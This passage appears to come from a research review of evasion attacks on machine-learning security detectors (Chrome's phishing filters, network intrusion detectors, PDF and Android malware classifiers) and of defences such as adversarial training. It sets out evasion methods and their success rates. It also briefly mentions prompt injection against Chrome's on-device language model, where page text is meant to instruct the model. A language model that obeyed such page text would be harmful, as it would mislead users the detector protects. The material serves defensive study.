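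The 2020 study considers three attackers. The white-box attacker knows the rules and their weights, the grey-box attacker knows only the rules, and the black-box attacker knows neither. All three can submit unlimited pages and see the exact score for each. To get these scores, the researchers added an instruction to their own copy of Chromium. Even the black-box attacker therefore needs a copy of the detector, and would have a harder time against one that ran only on a server and returned no score.

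The white-box attacker first decoded the rules, which took less time than in 2016. The researchers recovered 878 of the 995 features in about 12 hours by using text and links from real phishing and legitimate sites. The attack then made the change that lowered the score most at each step. The grey-box attack had to find out by trial which features mattered. The black-box attack altered existing parts of the page, then added material from legitimate sites if the score was still too high. None of the attacks changed the page's address.

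To check appearance, the researchers took screenshots before and after each attack, compared them pixel by pixel, and found no difference on any page. Screenshots cannot show whether a login form still works. For that, the researchers relied on choosing changes that should not affect how the page functions.

They started with 3,000 phishing sites and attacked the 305 that Google's filter detected. They also tested the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender whose workings are not public. TrafficLight had detected 32 of the 305 original pages.

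| Attacker | Knowledge of Google's filter | Evaded Google's filter | Average features changed on high-scoring pages | Evaded TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 1.65 | 0 of 32 |
| Grey-box | Rules | 305 of 305 | 6.91 | 16 of 32 |
| Black-box | Neither | 305 of 305 | 7.54 | 26 of 32 |

(High-scoring pages are the 131 with an original score of at least 0.9 but below 1. The black-box average covers only changes to existing parts of the page.)

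Knowing the filter made the attack more efficient but no more successful. On seven pages, the black-box attacker could not succeed by altering existing content alone and had to make at least 543 additions to each. Even so, every attack took less than a second per page on average.

The order was reversed against TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attack made a few small changes aimed at Google's rules, while the black-box attack changed more of the page in ways that did not depend on those rules. This is plausible, but they could not inspect TrafficLight to check it, and 32 pages is a small sample.

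The success rates apply only to pages that the filter had caught. The filter missed about 90 per cent of the original 3,000 pages, so most of these phishers did not need an evasion attack.

### Comparing new pages with known phishing pages

As a defence, Lei and colleagues propose Pelican, a program that compares a page's structure with those of recently detected phishing pages. If an attacker changes a few features of a detected page, most of its structure stays the same. Pelican measures how much of the old page remains in the new one, so adding material is not enough to hide the resemblance. It detected all 915 altered pages, one for each of the 305 originals in each of the three settings.

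The test compared each altered page with its own original, which is the easiest case. Pelican cannot recognise a disguised page if the attacker never released the original, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can do all the testing in private. Pelican could also raise false alarms, because a phishing page may copy the structure of a real login page, and the real page could then look like a disguised version of the fake. The proposed system first checks a list of trusted sites, which would protect well-known companies but not every small site.

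The researchers also suggest removing rules that are especially easy to exploit. Some rules that lower the score contain all the features of another such rule, so an attacker who satisfies the larger one gets both reductions. Without these overlaps, the black-box attack needed about 3,015 operations instead of 1,332 on the highest-scoring group of test pages. Removing them did not change the label of any of the 305 phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones. But for pages that scored just above the threshold, the number of operations rose only from 212 to 221.

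### Chrome's detector after 2016

Google later added an image classifier. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, found that the 2016 technique still worked against the older classifier, so they focused on the new one. The image classifier shrinks a screenshot of the page to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224, and passes it to a neural network. The network returns one benign score and 18 phishing scores, each with its own threshold. Google has hashed the labels, but the researchers suspect that the 18 categories stand for companies that phishers often imitate.

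They extracted the network from Chromium and found small changes that would make the shrunken screenshot look benign to it. They then worked backwards to a full-size page that would shrink to the altered image. This is a version of the inverse feature-mapping problem, but it is easier than in the Android case because many full-size images shrink to the same small one, and the attacker needs only one that still looks right. The image classifier had originally caught all 135 test pages, but it missed all of them after the changes. Two simple defences allowed it to catch most of them again.

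The filter still missed many undisguised pages. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (2024), Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues followed Chrome's on-device detection from 2019 to 2023 and measured a detection rate of 14 per cent. The filter consistently failed to block phishing pages without a login form. The researchers reported their early findings to Google in February 2021, and the Chrome team agreed and said improvements were under way.

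Neither of Chrome's two local models can produce a warning by itself, according to Chromium developer Daniel Rubery, who was answering a question from Hoang Nguyen Dai on the project's mailing list (*How visual model in client-side detection works?*, 2025). Rubery said that if a page crosses a model's threshold, Chrome sends data about it to Safe Browsing, which decides whether to show a warning. He explained that the developers design the local models to use few computing resources and catch as many suspicious pages as possible, and rely on the server to prevent false alarms. This contradicts the earlier account by Pourmohamad and colleagues, in which Chrome shows a warning as soon as either model's score crosses its threshold.

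In September 2025, detection was therefore still split between the browser and the server, as it had been in 2016. The weakness also remained, because a page that stayed below every local threshold did not trigger this server check. An attacker could still study the local models but not the server's classifier, and now had to get past two local models.

The rules and weights that Liang and colleagues recovered are probably out of date. Google now delivers the models separately from browser updates, and the Chromium source file *client side phishing model* includes a way for Google's server to withdraw a faulty model from users' devices. Google can therefore respond to a published attack without waiting for people to update their browsers. But each replacement is also sent to users' devices, where attackers can study it.

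In May 2025, Google added a language model to this system. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, explain that Chrome 137 uses Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the device, to look for fake technical-support pages. These pages try to convince people that their computer is infected so that they will pay for a repair or allow remote access. Chrome runs the model only when a page shows certain signs, such as trying to take control of the keyboard. It then gives the model the page's contents and asks questions about it, such as what its purpose is. Safe Browsing combines the answers with other information and makes the final decision.

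Google has two main reasons for running the model on the device. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so it may disappear before Google's crawlers find it. Some sites also show crawlers a harmless page and users a different one, and a model in the browser checks the page the user receives. Chrome sends the model's findings to Safe Browsing only for people who have chosen Enhanced Protection, its strictest security setting. Other users benefit indirectly when Google adds the scam sites it discovers to its blocklists. Google says in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* that it wants to extend the protection beyond technical-support scams.

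Bawa and colleagues are still studying two possible attacks. In prompt injection, a scammer puts text on the page that is meant to instruct the language model. In timing bypass, the page presumably shows its harmful content only after Chrome has examined it. Both are attacks in the website space, so a scammer could attempt them without access to anyone's device.

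## Network intrusion detectors, flow records and packets

A phisher can install Chrome and study its filter in private, but an attacker inside a company's network can rarely study the company's intrusion detector this way. The detector runs on a protected machine, examines the traffic that the border router passes to it and sends its alerts to security staff, so the attacker normally sees neither the detector nor its output.

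Networks carry data in packets, small units that each have a header and contents. The first intrusion detectors searched the contents, but this takes a lot of computing power and fails when the data is encrypted. Many newer detectors instead use a model to classify flow records. A flow is the series of packets exchanged between two endpoints, such as a laptop and a web server. Its record summarises the exchange in numbers, such as how long it lasted, how many packets and bytes each side sent, the mean packet size and the gaps between packets. The packets belong to the problem space and the record to the feature space.

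*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the features of CICFlowMeter, a common extraction program, into lengths, counts, times and speeds. Two of the paper's datasets describe each flow with 76 features, which can be represented with only four properties of each packet: header length, payload length, the gap before the next packet and a set of flags. Because so many features are computed from the same few properties, an attacker can seldom change one feature alone.

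### The arithmetic of a flow

In an invented example, a flow lasts two seconds and has 10 packets totaling 5,000 bytes, so the mean packet size is 500 bytes. The attacker believes a total of 9,000 bytes would look more benign.

| Invented flow | Packets | Total bytes | Mean size | Largest packet | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 800 | 2,500 |
| Vector with only the total changed | 10 | 9,000 | 500 | 800 | 2,500 |
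| Real flow with 400 bytes added to each packet | 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 1,200 | 4,500 |
| Real flow with eight extra packets of 500 bytes | 18 | 9,000 | 500 | 800 | 4,500 |

No flow can have the vector in the second row, because 10 packets with a mean of 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes. Raising the mean to 900 would not repair it, because the mean would then exceed the largest packet. The last two rows show real flows that reach the target, but each has side-effect features. The attacker could restore the speed to 2,500 bytes per second by stretching the flow to 3.6 seconds, but this would change the duration.

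Similar limits apply to time. In their preprint *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy say that an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. This is true if the number of packets stays the same, but a longer flow can have shorter gaps if the attacker adds enough packets.

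Some tests still ignore these dependencies or handle them only in part. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves the record of each malicious flow towards the average record of benign flows. But averaging the records of possible flows can produce a record that no flow could have. For example, if one flow has 10 packets of 500 bytes and another has 100 packets of 1,000 bytes, averaging each feature separately gives 55 packets, 52,500 bytes and a mean packet size of 750 bytes, yet 55 packets of that mean size carry only 41,250 bytes. The paper limits the perturbed values to a plausible range and acknowledges that this does not guarantee a realizable flow.

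Even if the values in a modified flow record are consistent with one another, the attack may no longer work. A flooding attack must keep its traffic rate high to overload a server, while a slow denial-of-service attack, which ties up the server with unfinished requests, needs a low rate. You et al. therefore treat whether the flow can exist and whether the attack still works as separate problems.

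### What the sender controls

An attacker usually controls one end of the connection, while the record describes both ends and is affected by the network between them.

| Quantity | What the sender can change | What else determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sender's packets | Can pad them, or shrink them if the attack can spare or split the data | Network limits on packet size |
| Number of the sender's packets | Can send extra ones | Losses that force the sender to repeat packets |
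| Gaps between the sender's packets | Can reschedule them | Delays on the way to the detector |
| Size, number and timing of replies | Can make different requests | The receiving machine |
| Duration and totals for the whole flow | Can change the sender's share | The replies and the network |
| Protocol and destination | Very little, because a change may end the attack | The service under attack |

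elShehaby and Matrawy say that attackers cannot access the features of the replies, because the receiving system determines them. This seems slightly too strict, since a request for a larger file usually brings a larger reply, but the attacker has no direct control over the numbers. The situation changes if the attacker runs both ends, as when an infected laptop communicates with the attacker's own server.

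*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) studies how blocked traffic can get past a censor's classifier. The traffic is not malicious, but the physical limits are the same as in attacks on intrusion detectors. The method assumes cooperating programs at both ends, which shape an application's traffic as it passes through. These programs can pad or delay packets, but they cannot safely shrink them or send them before they arrive from the application.

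### What each kind of attack presupposes

In their 2021 paper on network detectors, Apruzzese and colleagues start with an attacker who already controls at least one device in the network and wants to stay unnoticed. They then consider how this attacker could obtain each kind of access.

An attacker can learn some of a detector's features more easily than they can get its trained model or training data. All network detectors analyse packets or summaries of packets, so an expert can guess many of the features, though probably not all of them. The trained model is much harder to reach because only a few selected devices can contact the machine that holds it. Access to the training data depends on who built the detector. A company that built its own keeps the data somewhere on its network, but the vendor holds the data for a commercial product, so the attacker would have to break into the vendor's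 systems too.

Learning the verdicts is also difficult. The attacker cannot see the console where alerts appear, and every test sends more suspicious traffic through the network. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways to get feedback:

- The detector may be part of a system that blocks malicious traffic automatically, so the attacker can check which messages arrive.
- The attacker may gain access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely.
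- The attacker may buy the same commercial product and test traffic on it in private, although the company's settings may differ.

Changing data inside the detector is among the least realistic options for an attacker. An attacker can lengthen a flow by making the malware pause between messages, but falsifying the flow's recorded duration requires control of the component that turns traffic into records. Apruzzese and colleagues think an attacker with such control would not need to evade the detector.

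That objection is weaker when the features and the verdict are computed on different machines. Many routers compute flow records and send them to a detector elsewhere. An intruder who controlled such a router could falsify the records without being able to alter the verdict directly. This is probably the most plausible way for an intruder to gain write access to a network detector's features, though the intruder could also withhold the records.

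Most of the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues found in the literature up to March 2021 changed feature vectors. Two exceptions from 2019 changed the traffic itself. In one, the attackers knew some of the features and modified the contents of packets without feedback from the detector, which lowered the detection rate from 99.9 to 70 per cent. In the other, a program added redundant data to botnet traffic and evaded the detector almost 80 per cent of the time, using a few dozen queries. Apruzzese and colleagues consider the attack without feedback more realistic.

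### The argument that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy are more sceptical. Their preprint first appeared in 2023, and the current draft is from March 2026. They use an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the conditions for reaching it. One branch covers feature vectors, which an outsider cannot normally reach. The other covers packets, which an attacker can change. But the altered packets must remain valid, the attack must still work, and the attacker must know enough about the detector to choose useful changes. They doubt that outsiders can get this knowledge, since network detectors are not designed to answer queries. They also object that many supposedly black-box studies let the attacker know the feature set or the extraction program.

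They add that researchers have rarely tested whether altered traffic can still do harm, and cite a 2023 survey that reached the same conclusion. But Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2021 that many papers had verified this. The two accounts probably rest on different standards. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded whether researchers considered perturbations that preserve the attack, which is easier than running the altered attack against a target.

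elShehaby and Matrawy find three attacks that come close to being practical, each with a catch.

An attacker can alter traffic without any feedback from the detector. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) tested this on detectors whose training data had gone out of date. The alterations added between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets and kept the packets valid. Some lowered the detection rate, and others backfired.

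In another attack, from 2025, the attacker infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times and processor load, which also vary for reasons unrelated to the detector. In the third, from 2023, the attacker trains an imitation of the detector and tests traffic on that. This needs no queries to the detector, but elShehaby and Matrawy object that the attacker in the study had half of the target's training data.

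They conclude that these attacks could still be dangerous, a weaker claim than their title suggests. They also say that changing packets will more than likely damage the network function or the attack. That seems too broad, because the 2024 study shows that random padding can leave a packet valid.

### What retraining does to an attack

Retraining could make an attacker's knowledge out of date. To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three detectors on flow records from a public dataset created in 2018: a simple neural network, a convolutional neural network (a type common in image recognition) and a linear support vector machine.

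The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the whole model and could edit the feature vector directly. They took gradients from one day's model and used them to attack that model and the versions produced by the next two daily retrainings. They tried FGSM, PGD and a third gradient method. Each retraining used a random sample of old and new data, without adversarial examples.

Accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, fell from over 99 per cent to between 15 and 84 per cent on the day of the attack. After one retraining, it was at least 93 per cent for every detector and method. The researchers also perturbed the benign flows, so lower accuracy can mean missed attacks, false alarms or both. The results for PGD show the difference between the two kinds of error.

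| Detector | Detection rate before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two | False-alarm rate on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% | Under 1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | About 75% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | About 70% |

(The last column is calculated from the published figures, which fit a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign flows.)

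The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 58 per cent, but it still caught 92 per cent of the malicious flows. Most of its errors were false alarms on benign flows, which a real attacker would have no reason to alter. Evasion did lower the simple network's detection rate, and retraining restored most of it. After retraining, the support vector machine's results matched those from before the attack to three decimal places. This is surprising for a linear model retrained partly on the same data, and elShehaby and Matrawy offer only the general explanation that retraining shifts a model's weights. The result needs replication over more than three days.

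The attacker in this experiment also never adapts to the retraining. Wu and colleagues retrained both the censor and the evader after each round of a contest. After four rounds, the evader still succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time when it could see a connection's opening packets before altering them.

Retraining mainly hinders attackers who depend on the model's gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy consider such attackers unrealistic. They regard blind changes to packets as the most practical attack and expect retraining to have little effect on it.

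### Attacks on real traffic in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies build the altered flow packet by packet, so the numbers in the record are automatically consistent. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also shows how an outsider can get feedback. The attacker knows nothing about the design of the detector, which drops traffic it flags as malicious. The attacker sends probes with the same packet sizes and timing as the planned attack but harmless contents. A reply shows that the probe got through.

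A program learns from these results when to change the timing of packets or add extra ones, so that the flow resembles benign traffic. Across six detectors and 12 kinds of attack, an average of about 97 per cent of malicious flows went undetected, including any that the detectors would have missed without these changes. The program typically needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes to reach its final success rate. Against one detector, it reached about 36 per cent of that rate after 200 probes and 89 per cent after 1,000.

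This weakens the claim that outsiders cannot query a network detector, at least for detectors that block traffic. A detector that only alerts staff would not give outsiders the same signal. The probes also far outnumber the few dozen that Apruzzese and colleagues considered unlikely to attract attention, although Liu and colleagues note that a single data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second.

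Liu and colleagues checked whether the attacks still worked by measuring the bandwidth of two kinds of flood, and found almost no change. Bandwidth is a reasonable test for a flood, whose effect depends on its rate, but it provides little evidence about the botnet and web attacks in the same study. The main reason to think those attacks still worked is that the method keeps the original packets and adds ones that the destination discards.

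The program by You et al. lengthens packets, changes the gaps between them and adds flags. After each packet, it recalculates the flow's features and receives a reward for moving the flow towards a benign label and keeping the traffic rate close to the original. On average, 92.78 per cent of the flows that six detectors had caught evaded them after these changes. During training, the program needs the detector's class probabilities, which provide far more feedback than seeing whether a probe was blocked or delivered.

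The altered traffic must follow rules meant to preserve the attack, such as keeping the original contents of each packet, and is then compared with the original traffic. The comparison shows that slow denial-of-service attacks are difficult to disguise because padding raises the traffic rate. The versions that evaded detection differed from the original rate by 33 to 63 per cent on average, depending on the detector. They were not run against a real server, so it is unclear whether they would still tie one up.

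The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) changes only the timing of packets. Many detectors for industrial networks divide traffic into time windows and compute features for each. In a hypothetical case, a burst of 20 packets arrives just before a window ends. If the sender slightly delays half of them, 10 packets fall into the next window and neither window contains the full burst.

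This attack needs no queries and no model of benign traffic, but the attacker has to estimate the length and start of the windows. It lowered detection for flows with enough packets to move between windows and had almost no effect on others. An attack that used queries succeeded more often. The contents and order of the packets stay the same, so the malicious function probably survives unless it depends on precise timing.

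Experiments by Wu and colleagues show that an attack succeeds much less often when it must run in real time. Their program alters a blocked application's traffic to make a classifier label it as a particular permitted application. The classifier uses at most the first 30 packets. When the program had all of these packets before altering any, it succeeded 82.0 per cent of the time on one dataset and 81.8 per cent on another. When it had to process each packet before receiving the next, success fell to 33.2 and 5.6 per cent. A study that alters complete recordings can therefore greatly overestimate an attack's success on a live connection, even if every altered flow is realizable.

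| Study | Changes to the traffic | Feedback from the target detector | Evidence that the traffic still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Timing and extra packets | Whether probes get through | Bandwidth of two kinds of flood |
| You and colleagues | Packet length, timing and flags | Class probabilities | Rules and comparison with the original traffic |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Timing | None | Packet contents and order stay the same |
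| Wu and colleagues | Padding and delays | None during use | Validity checks and tests on an emulated network |

The evidence that altered attacks evade detection is much better than the evidence that they would succeed, so the sceptics' objection still holds on whether they would succeed. All four studies also start from recorded traffic, in which the replies are fixed. A real server might respond differently to the altered packets, and the attacker would have to change the program that sends them. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) defines "host-space" perturbations against network detectors, presumably meaning changes made on the machine that produces the traffic.

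Defenders can also use information that a single flow record does not contain. *IDSMorph* (2026) presents a detector that uses which services a machine contacts and in what order. Its performance fell by less than 2 points when attackers with full knowledge of benign traffic patterns imitated normal packets, and by less than 3 when they also imitated how legitimate users move between services. These results apply only to the imitation strategies tested. An attacker who copied every observed service access could remove the evidence, but would have to carry out the intrusion using only the services that a legitimate user contacts.

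## PDF and Android detectors hardened in one space and attacked in another

Retraining on newer traffic can make an attacker's knowledge outdated, but it doesn't train the detector on disguised attacks. In adversarial training, the developer alters malicious examples until they evade the detector, labels them malicious and trains on them. Developers often alter feature vectors because building and testing working files takes much longer. Most attackers, though, can only alter the file. Hardening on altered vectors therefore protects against them only if the detector also detects altered malicious files.

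### The min-max problem

Adversarial training combines two searches. The inner search simulates an attacker by starting from a training example and looking for the permitted change that makes the detector most wrong. The outer search adjusts the detector to minimize its error on these worst cases. Each adjustment may create new worst cases, so the developer repeats both searches many times.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, a paper on attacking and hardening Android detectors, give the standard formula. In slightly different symbols, it is:

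min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(M_θ(x′), y) ]

M_θ is the model, and θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, such as the model's weights. Each training example has a feature vector x and a correct label y. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets further from y. The attacker picks x′ from Δ(x) to make the loss large, and the developer picks θ to make it small.

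Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a malicious app and 2.0 on the app's best disguise, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training, which minimizes loss on the original app, would produce A, while adversarial training, which minimizes loss on the best disguise, would produce B. This is why hardening often reduces accuracy on unaltered objects.

The choice of Δ(x) determines which attacks the detector learns to resist. If Δ(x) contains every vector within some distance of x, it includes vectors that no file can have. If it contains only the vectors of working files, the developer has to know what an attacker can do to a file.

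The first theorem in the Android section implies that a detector that resists every vector in Δ(x) also resists attacks with real files, as long as Δ(x) includes every vector an attacker can produce. If Δ(x) also includes vectors that no attacker can produce, training the detector to resist them may reduce its accuracy.

### PDF files and conserved features

Researchers tested this on PDF malware in 2019. A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. Structure-based detectors record which paths the tree contains, such as the path from the root to a piece of JavaScript. Content-based detectors use measurements such as the number of font objects.

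Both kinds of detector were known to be open to evasion. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that a 2014 attack on PDFRate, a content-based detector, inserted extra material into malicious files and lowered their scores from nearly 100 per cent to a median of about 33 per cent.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, hardened PDF detectors by training them on altered feature vectors. The search that produced these vectors could change any feature, with a penalty for large changes. They then attacked the detectors with real files, made by a program that inserted, deleted and swapped objects in malicious PDFs. A sandbox checked whether each altered file was still malicious.

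Hardening in the feature space gave the structure-based detectors only limited protection against the real files, while the content-based detectors remained robust. One likely reason for the limited protection is that moving or deleting a single object can change many paths at once. The simulated attacker used in training is penalized for every feature it changes, so it would rarely try this, but a real attacker can do it with one edit.

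Tong and colleagues then added what they call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. For example, a PDF that attacks through JavaScript has to contain a script and some way of starting it, so the matching paths are conserved. During training, the inner search could not change these features. This restriction substantially improved robustness for both kinds of detector.

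Holding conserved features fixed removes some impossible vectors from Δ(x), such as a script-based attack with no script. The detector can then learn to rely on evidence that the attacker can't remove. But someone must first identify the conserved features, which depend on how the malware works. A file that exploits a font-handling flaw, for example, may not need a script.

Tong and colleagues also hardened detectors on real files made by one attack. Those detectors did worse against a variety of other attacks than detectors hardened with the feature-space model, so realistic examples from a single attack can be too narrow to train on.

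### Three domains compared in 2023

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues studied the same question in three domains in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They trained some models on realistic adversarial examples and others on unrealistic ones, which may break constraints that real objects must satisfy, and then attacked all the models with realistic examples.

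In botnet detection, the unrealistic examples protected the models about as well as the realistic ones. In text classification and Windows malware detection, they brought only a limited improvement. To explain the difference, the researchers examined how the models represented the two kinds of example internally. Unrealistic examples are probably useful when they change the model's internal values in much the same way as real attacks do, but a developer has to generate some real attacks to check this.

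Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, call the problem a robustness gap and attribute it to side-effect features. They relaxed the rules on these features during training so that the inner search could cover a wider range. This errs on the side of allowing too much, which is safer than allowing too little if the aim is to cover every real app.

Their detector also has a second model that flags apps unlike those in the training data. If the first model labels an app benign but the second flags it, the detector returns "not sure" and the app needs further analysis. An attacker therefore has to get past both models.

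Accuracy stayed above 83 per cent under 27 attacks on one Android dataset and above 81 per cent under 30 attacks on another. Hardening lowered accuracy by less than 2.16 per cent when there was no attack. The second model also flags a small share of ordinary apps, which somebody has to examine.

The exception was a mimicry attack, which makes malware resemble several benign apps in turn and keeps whichever version evades the detector. With 10 benign apps to copy on one dataset and 30 on the other, it fell outside the range that Li and colleagues claim to cover.

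Some of the protection the detector learned from feature vectors carried over to real altered apps. Against these apps, it did better than the commercial scanners from Symantec and Comodo, about as well as Microsoft's, and worse than those from Avira and ESET. The comparison favours the scanners because the attacker knew the research detector's features but not the scanners'.

### The Android competition of 2025

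A competition at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning tested the same detectors against both kinds of attack. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the competition's rules and the detector that won its feature-space track. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested them on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and barred detectors from the two attack tracks if their false-alarm rate exceeded 1 per cent.

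In Track 1, attackers altered vectors of DREBIN features. Each vector recorded whether each of about 1.46 million items was present, and attackers could change at most 25, 50 or 100 features. In Track 2, they altered the apps themselves, again with a limit of 100 changed features. The detection rate at the limit of 100 decided the result of both tracks.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, no attack | Track 1, 25 changes | Track 1, 50 changes | Track 1, 100 changes | Track 2, real apps |
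|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |

(DeepTrust was not an official entrant in Track 2. The rates without an attack come from Track 1, and C-PCT's was 59.2 per cent in Track 2.)

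SVM-CB limits the weight of features whose meaning shifts over time. C-PCT trains a neural network in stages and encourages each new version to match the old one's correct predictions. Neither is designed mainly to resist evasion.

DeepTrust came first in both tracks and DREBIN last, but the detectors between them changed order. In Track 1, C-PCT came fourth, far behind Sec-SVM, and caught 3 of the 1,250 malicious apps at the highest limit. In Track 2, it caught 448 and came second, ahead of Sec-SVM, even though it missed about 40 per cent of unaltered malware.

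All five detectors did better against real apps than against altered vectors. The number of malicious apps DeepTrust caught barely fell against the real apps, from 979 to 971. Against altered vectors, at the limit of 100, it caught far more than the other detectors but still missed four malicious apps in five. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe its lead there as 266 per cent, which is correct as a relative difference between detection rates of 19.9 and 5.4 per cent.

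### How DeepTrust works

DeepTrust consists of two neural networks hardened by training on altered feature vectors. The search for these alterations could change up to 100 features for the first network and 75 for the second, and it chose the features to which the loss was most sensitive. The first network is harder to evade, and the second raises fewer false alarms.

The first network scores each app, and its result is final if it confidently classifies the app as malicious. Otherwise the second network scores the app. If the second network doesn't flag it either, a check for unusual apps determines whether to use the second network's score or the first's. The attacker sees only one score at a time and does not know which network produced it, so a change that lowers one network's score may seem to have no effect, or may switch the decision to the other network.

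Most of the gain against small changes came from the adversarial training. The first network alone caught 47.0 per cent of malware after 25 changes, slightly more than the full system, but its false-alarm rate of 1.7 per cent would have disqualified it. Combining the networks brought the false-alarm rate under the limit and raised the detection rate after 100 changes from 12.4 to 19.9 per cent.

Stronger training did not always help. In separate experiments with a simpler network, some of the most aggressive settings reduced the detection rate on unaltered malware to below 50 per cent. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues suspect that the training produced unrealistic examples that made it harder for the network to learn. A large Δ(x) protects against unforeseen attacks but can ruin a detector if the developer makes it too large.

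The designers also chose their training settings by measuring performance against feature-space attacks limited to 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same limits as in the competition. The rules allowed this, but it makes Track 2 the better evidence of protection against new attacks.

### What else changed between the tracks

The organisers changed several conditions at once, so the difference between the two spaces may not explain the whole gap between 19.9 and 77.7 per cent.

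| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows the features and sees the detector's score | Does not know the features but sees the score |
| Possible changes | Adds features, and removes those that the rules allow | Adds items taken from benign apps, or disguises names in the malware |
| Check on each change | Fixed rules about which features may change | The altered app must build without errors |
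| Cost of one attempt | Scoring a vector | Building an app, extracting its features and scoring it |
| Defender's features | DREBIN's features or some of them | Any features the defender can extract |

Both attacks use a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful combinations of changes, mixes them and randomly alters them. In Track 2, each attempt takes far more computation, so an attacker with a fixed amount of time can try fewer combinations. The attacker also has fewer changes to choose from and doesn't know which of them the detector can measure.

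The Track 2 result is therefore strong evidence about one attack, in which the attacker modifies apps with limited knowledge of the detector. That attack was strong enough to reduce DREBIN's detection rate from 77 to 4 per cent. But neither track tested an attacker who had read DeepTrust's code and could search for changes that fool both networks at once. The 2019 attack on Sec-SVM assumed an attacker with that kind of knowledge.

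In a fairer comparison, both attackers would have the same knowledge and number of attempts, and the researchers would record the feature vector of every app built in Track 2. They could then see whether the feature-space attacker had reached lower scores by using vectors that no app can have or by searching longer.

The competition had a third track without attacks, which measured how well detectors performed as apps changed over time. DREBIN came first, DeepTrust a close second and C-PCT last. A detector's resistance to evasion is evidently separate from its resistance to ageing.

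### Training against an attacker that learns

A developer using real modifications in adversarial training has to decide which ones to train on. McFadden and colleagues kept the 2019 Android attack's approach of adding benign code from a catalogue, but replaced the method of choosing the pieces.

Their program, REPLICANT, learns by trial and error. It receives a reward when a modified app evades the detector and a penalty for each added piece and each failed submission. It applies what it has learned to new apps, whereas earlier Android attacks worked out the changes to every app from scratch. REPLICANT trains on a substitute detector and then attacks the real one, which returns only a label.

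McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and target across seven detectors and three feature sets. On average, REPLICANT evaded the target with 78.8 per cent of the malware within 20 submissions, compared with 65.2 per cent for the 2019 method under the same conditions. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, REPLICANT succeeded with 96.6 per cent of the malware, using an average of 3.6 submissions.

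To harden each detector, the researchers gave the program full access to it, as a developer would have. They trained a new attacker against the current detector, added every evasive example it found during training to the detector's training data and retrained the detector. They repeated this 15 times. For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with examples from the 2019 method.

| Training examples from | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by the 2019 method |
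|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The 2019 method | 62.4% | 35.6% |

(Averages over seven detectors, against attackers with full access.)

Both methods used the same catalogue, so the realism of the changes cannot explain the difference. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to the variety of changes. The 2019 method tends to reuse the same few pieces, and the detector learns to resist those. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it is still learning, and every successful one becomes a training example. Tong and colleagues had found something similar with PDFs, where training on one realistic attack gave narrow protection.

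Results for individual detectors varied widely around the averages. Hardening a linear detector with the 2019 method left it almost completely defenceless, while hardening it with REPLICANT's examples reduced evasion to about 10 per cent. But against a neural network called HCC, the 2019 attack still succeeded about half the time after either kind of training.

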